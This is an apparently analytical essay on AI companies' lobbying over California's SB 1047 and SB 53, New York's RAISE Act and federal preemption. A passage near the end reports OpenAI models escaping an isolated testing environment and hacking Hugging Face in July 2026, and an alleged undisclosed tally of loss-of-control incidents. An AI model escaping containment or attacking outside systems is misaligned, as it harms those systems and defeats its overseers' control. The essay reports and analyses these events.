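Senator Wiener's office later pointed out that all three companies had made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols. OpenAI made some of these commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Saunders and Kokotajlo list others from an international summit in Seoul. The Assembly committee found that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement".

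The bill backed these promises with outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the threat of a lawsuit. A company can rewrite a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead or new managers arrive. Wiener gave this as a reason for a law, saying nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face.

The overlap weakens Meta's complaint about missing standards. A company that promises to test for dangerous capabilities must think some useful tests exist. But Meta could honestly make that promise and still fear a lawsuit under SB 1047, because under a voluntary commitment it chooses the tests and decides whether it has passed, while under the bill a court might later find its choice unreasonable. The companies had much less reason to object to publishing the plans they said they already had.

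### How well the federal defence holds up

The companies had serious arguments against SB 1047. AI models are used across state lines, the worst harms would be a matter of national security, and one competent federal regulator would probably do better than several states. Someone who feared an AI catastrophe could also think the bill was badly designed, because a model's size is only a rough guide to its danger and the science of testing models was new.

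Elected officials shared some of these doubts. In a letter released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely wrote to the California legislature about its bills. After the August amendments, she and other members of Congress wrote in a second letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that the bill had improved but that the way it worked still had "substantial problems". Their opposition shows that the objections weren't merely a cover for corporate interests, although several of these members represented Silicon Valley.

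The argument for leaving AI regulation to the federal government was weak in 2024 because no comparable federal law was close to passing. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on acting before that year's elections. Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence of progress, but the Republican platform already promised to repeal it. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would. Saunders and Kokotajlo noted that if Congress did act, its law could override California's. A company whose only objection was that the rules should be federal could therefore have accepted the bill as a stopgap.

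Stein-Perlman writes that OpenAI, Google and Meta "were caught lobbying against the relevant part" of the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets common rules for the whole bloc, so the complaint about a patchwork of laws hardly applies to it. The companies may have had good objections to the European text, but their resistance to regulation clearly did not depend on a US state being the regulator.

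Meta's conduct fits the defence best, because Sherman explained what he thought was wrong with the bill and the Assembly committee conceded part of his point about modified models. Google's formal position allowed for a better bill, but its reported objections give little idea of what that bill would contain. OpenAI relied almost entirely on the claim that the federal government should act, without naming a binding safety rule it wanted adopted. One critic asked whether OpenAI would support SB 1047's requirements if Congress passed them as a federal law, and the answer isn't clear from Kwon's letter.

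## SB 53, the RAISE Act and the push to override state laws

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 reported in June 2025. It recommended that California trust companies to design their own safety practices but verify their claims about those practices. Senator Wiener turned this recommendation into SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents but lets them decide what the plans contain. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

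### What SB 53 requires

The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the new name for SB 1047's safety and security protocol. The framework describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures its models against theft. The law sets no standard for any of this. It "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage the risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

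Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one in which the model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The company must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Every three months it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and private individuals cannot sue, according to the National Law Review.

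The bill was stronger before September 2025. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature removed or cut several provisions:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- fines of up to $10 million
- whistleblower protection for contractors
- the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- publication of risk assessments for models used only inside the company

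Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The maximum fine fell sharply, to 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a trivial share for the biggest companies.

SB 53's whistleblower protection also became narrower, covering only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) criticised this limit in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. California already protected any employee who reported a breach of the law, but SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law.

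### How much Anthropic had asked for

SB 53 is much closer to the plan Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than SB 1047 ever was.

| Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Companies publish a safety plan and decide what goes into it | Yes, for large developers |
| Before any harm, the state can act over missing or ignored plans and false statements | Yes, through fines |
| The state can also act against an imminent catastrophe | No equivalent power |
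| No new state office to set safety standards | Yes; an existing emergency agency receives reports |
| 15 days to report an incident | Yes, with a 24-hour rule for imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection only for direct employees who report lies about the plan or breaches of it | Direct employees only, but they can also report serious dangers |
| A poor plan counts against the company in court after a catastrophe | No |

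The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic shaped the law, since the working group's report and Newsom's veto pushed in the same direction. The last row matters most. In 2024 Anthropic defended letting companies write their own plans by arguing that liability would give them a reason to write good ones. SB 53 still lets companies write their own plans, but Senator Wiener's office says it does "not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Victims can still sue under existing law, but a company that publishes a vague plan and follows it is unlikely to be penalized under SB 53.

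Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, days after the amendments. It praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and listed three improvements it still wanted: a threshold that would not miss powerful models, more detail about companies' tests, and power for regulators to update the rules. Anthropic did not ask for the audits or its old liability clause.

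### Stein-Perlman's verdict on the companies

That month, Stein-Perlman wrote that strong regulation was "not on the table" and that every American frontier company opposed it to some degree. He doesn't define strong regulation, but he evidently means rules that go beyond disclosure. He mentions but doesn't discuss an awkward exception, Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047.

Stein-Perlman called SB 53 "particularly light-touch" and credited Anthropic with supporting it. Meta said the bill was a step in the right direction, but only after it had passed the legislature and was awaiting Newsom's decision. He gives no position for Google. The committee's September analysis still listed the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents both Google and Meta, as "oppose unless amended", although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest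 changes.

Stein-Perlman appears to have published nothing on these bills since then, so his verdicts describe the companies as they stood in September 2025.

### Whether OpenAI's letter was deceitful

He criticized OpenAI most harshly, saying it opposed SB 53 with a "wrong/deceitful" letter. Chris Lehane, who leads the company's policy advocacy, had written to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it already had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models. Lehane's proposal would have let OpenAI satisfy California's rules almost at once.

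Critics annotated a copy of the letter and called it "misleading at best". Their best point is that a company can sign a code without obeying it, and California would have had no way to check. The federal agreement was also voluntary, so OpenAI could leave it. The European code requires companies to publish safety documents only where necessary, while SB 53 requires publication outright.

Several of Lehane's warnings also had little to do with the bill. He urged Newsom to spare startups, but the bill's main duties already applied only to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, a threshold the legislature later raised. He warned of a "liability regime" that could drive small developers away, though SB 53 created no new liability for harm. He argued that states cannot run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise, but the bill did not require California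 to test anything.

But Lehane never named SB 53, so he could say he was discussing state regulation in general. His statement that the European code resembled "many" of California's proposals was true. The annotators also overreached when they read his remark about startups as a threat that OpenAI itself would leave the state. The sentence closest to a falsehood called OpenAI "a non-profit", although its products came from a for-profit business that the non-profit controlled.

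"Misleading" is therefore fair. "Deceitful" implies that Lehane meant to mislead. That is plausible, because a policy chief would know what the bill contained, but the letter alone can't prove it. Even "opposed" is stronger than the formal record supports. The committee's summary of the opposition named trade associations and no AI company, and the law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that leading labs "did not publicly oppose" the bill's passage. Still, OpenAI's request would have left the law with almost no force against OpenAI.

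### Too weak to matter, or substantially good

Stein-Perlman's own impression is that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act are "too weak to move the needle nontrivially". But experts he trusts are more optimistic, so on balance he thinks the bills would be substantially good, "for reasons I don't really understand".

This is consistent, because people can act on expert judgment that differs from their own impression. But he doesn't name his experts or give their arguments, so readers can't judge whether his trust is deserved.

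*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) offers one argument that such experts might make. It argues that governments that regulate too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 would ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. On this view, the law could matter a great deal even if it never directly stops a dangerous release. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic.

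The first serious test supported Stein-Perlman's own impression. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions probably explain why. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the September 2025 amendments had limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

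The public might have learned little even from a reportable incident, because companies' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state only has to publish anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

OpenAI then asked for a stronger law, saying in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This was a striking change for a company that had sought a way around the state's rules a year earlier, though it came only after OpenAI's own models had caused the problem. The request also gives the optimists some support, because California could amend an existing law instead of starting again.

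On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. He alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, but doesn't mention SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which SB 53's fines could not achieve. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

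### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill. The text allowed fines of up to $30 million before the governor signed it, Mintz noted, though it gave whistleblowers no protection. Stein-Perlman lists three trade groups that opposed the bill: the Computer and Communications Industry Association; the AI Alliance, which represents Meta; and Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta. As with SB 1047, the groups' opposition is only indirect evidence of what the companies wanted.

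Stein-Perlman also notes that Anthropic's Jack Clark was critical of the bill, but doesn't explain Clark's objections. He says Clark mostly argues that regulation is premature or should not be burdensome, and sometimes stresses competition with China. Lehane has made similar arguments for OpenAI. He said that "maybe the biggest risk" was missing out on the opportunity, which is close to Clark's remark about America failing to use AI. But Stein-Perlman calls Anthropic's advocacy "otherwise reasonable" and Lehane's deceptive, so in his view the two men differ in their honesty and in the policies their companies propose.

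Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment in March 2026, bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The two states' laws still differ in some ways. Illinois has since passed a third law of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

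In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois. This is compatible with Clark's criticism of the New York bill if Clark objected to an early draft and Anthropic supported the version Hochul negotiated. But Amodei doesn't mention the criticism, so someone who read only his essay would think Anthropic had backed the bill throughout.

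### Federal preemption

Federal preemption, a federal law or policy that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules, could override all these laws. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman wrote that companies other than Anthropic supported it "even without an adequate federal framework". He lists Meta and OpenAI as supporters and says Google wanted preemption together with a light federal framework. Google's position fits his summary only if one agrees with him that a light framework would be inadequate. He also says all three companies backed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

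Congress had not enacted preemption by the end of November 2026, but the Trump administration had tried to get much of the way there without it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the main steps:

- In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.
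- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. Courts have not settled the question. The task force joined a suit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado over a law that covered high-risk uses of AI, not catastrophes. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) counts this as the task force's first win because the court blocked enforcement. But Colorado's attorney general had already agreed to a pause, and the state then replaced the law. Broadband Breakfast says this happened before any court ruled on the suits, so the order blocking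 enforcement probably did not decide whether the law was valid.

The leading bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what SB 53 does, as well as the audit requirement that was cut from it. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects the public more than the federal one. If Congress agrees, a state could still pass something like SB 1047. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes her version more likely, though the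 White House may resist.

Stein-Perlman was right that Anthropic opposed preemption, but the company doesn't oppose it in every form. In 2025 it said that frontier safety rules would best be set federally, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Amodei's essay, says Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. It says that even then, states should keep their power over matters the federal law doesn't cover, such as child safety.

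### Money for campaigns

Companies can also influence these laws by helping to elect lawmakers. In August and September 2025, technology companies and investors announced three super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future said it had more than $100 million and involved Lehane and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars each to Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project.

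Stein-Perlman predicted that Leading the Future would "presumably" be deceptive. He based this on the past conduct of Lehane and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and on the group's plan to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC he calls "low-integrity". This was a guess about a group that had barely started, so it should carry less weight than his judgement of a letter anyone can read. Also, Meta's money came directly from the company, but the involvement of OpenAI's executives in Leading the Future does not make the group's spending OpenAI's own.

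Annotations on Lehane's letter raised a different worry, that politicians may not know which policies they must accept to keep such a group from funding their opponents. A super PAC can therefore affect a vote without spending anything. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would also put "substantial financial backing" behind its proposals on model testing and lost jobs, but he gave no figure.

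### Whether Anthropic still opposes more than transparency

Stein-Perlman's complaint that Anthropic opposes nearly everything beyond transparency was roughly right in September 2025. Amodei later wrote that the company had concluded transparency was "the right approach at that time", because nobody yet knew exactly what form the risks would take. But choosing transparency first is not quite the same as opposing everything else, and the 2024 liability plan had gone beyond transparency. Europe is another partial exception, since Stein-Perlman says Anthropic was not among the companies caught lobbying against the EU AI Act.

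The complaint no longer holds, because in June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation", citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find security flaws. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator must approve before they fly. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators review the most powerful models, and that the government be able to block or deter the release of any that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would rise with repeated violations and depend on a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if the developer was also large enough.

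OpenAI's federal proposal, published eight days earlier, also included outside evaluation, but its evaluator could not block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build more powerful AI. He still rejects a general pause.

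These proposals reverse much of what Anthropic argued about pre-harm enforcement in 2024. Amodei says the risks have changed, which is a reasonable explanation because much of the company's case against SB 1047 was that detailed rules were premature. A sceptic could answer that proposing a strict law is easy when Congress is unlikely to pass it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". But Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators inside the company, which takes some effort whatever Congress does. A stronger test will come when a legislature takes up a bill with these powers and Anthropic has to decide whether to support the text.
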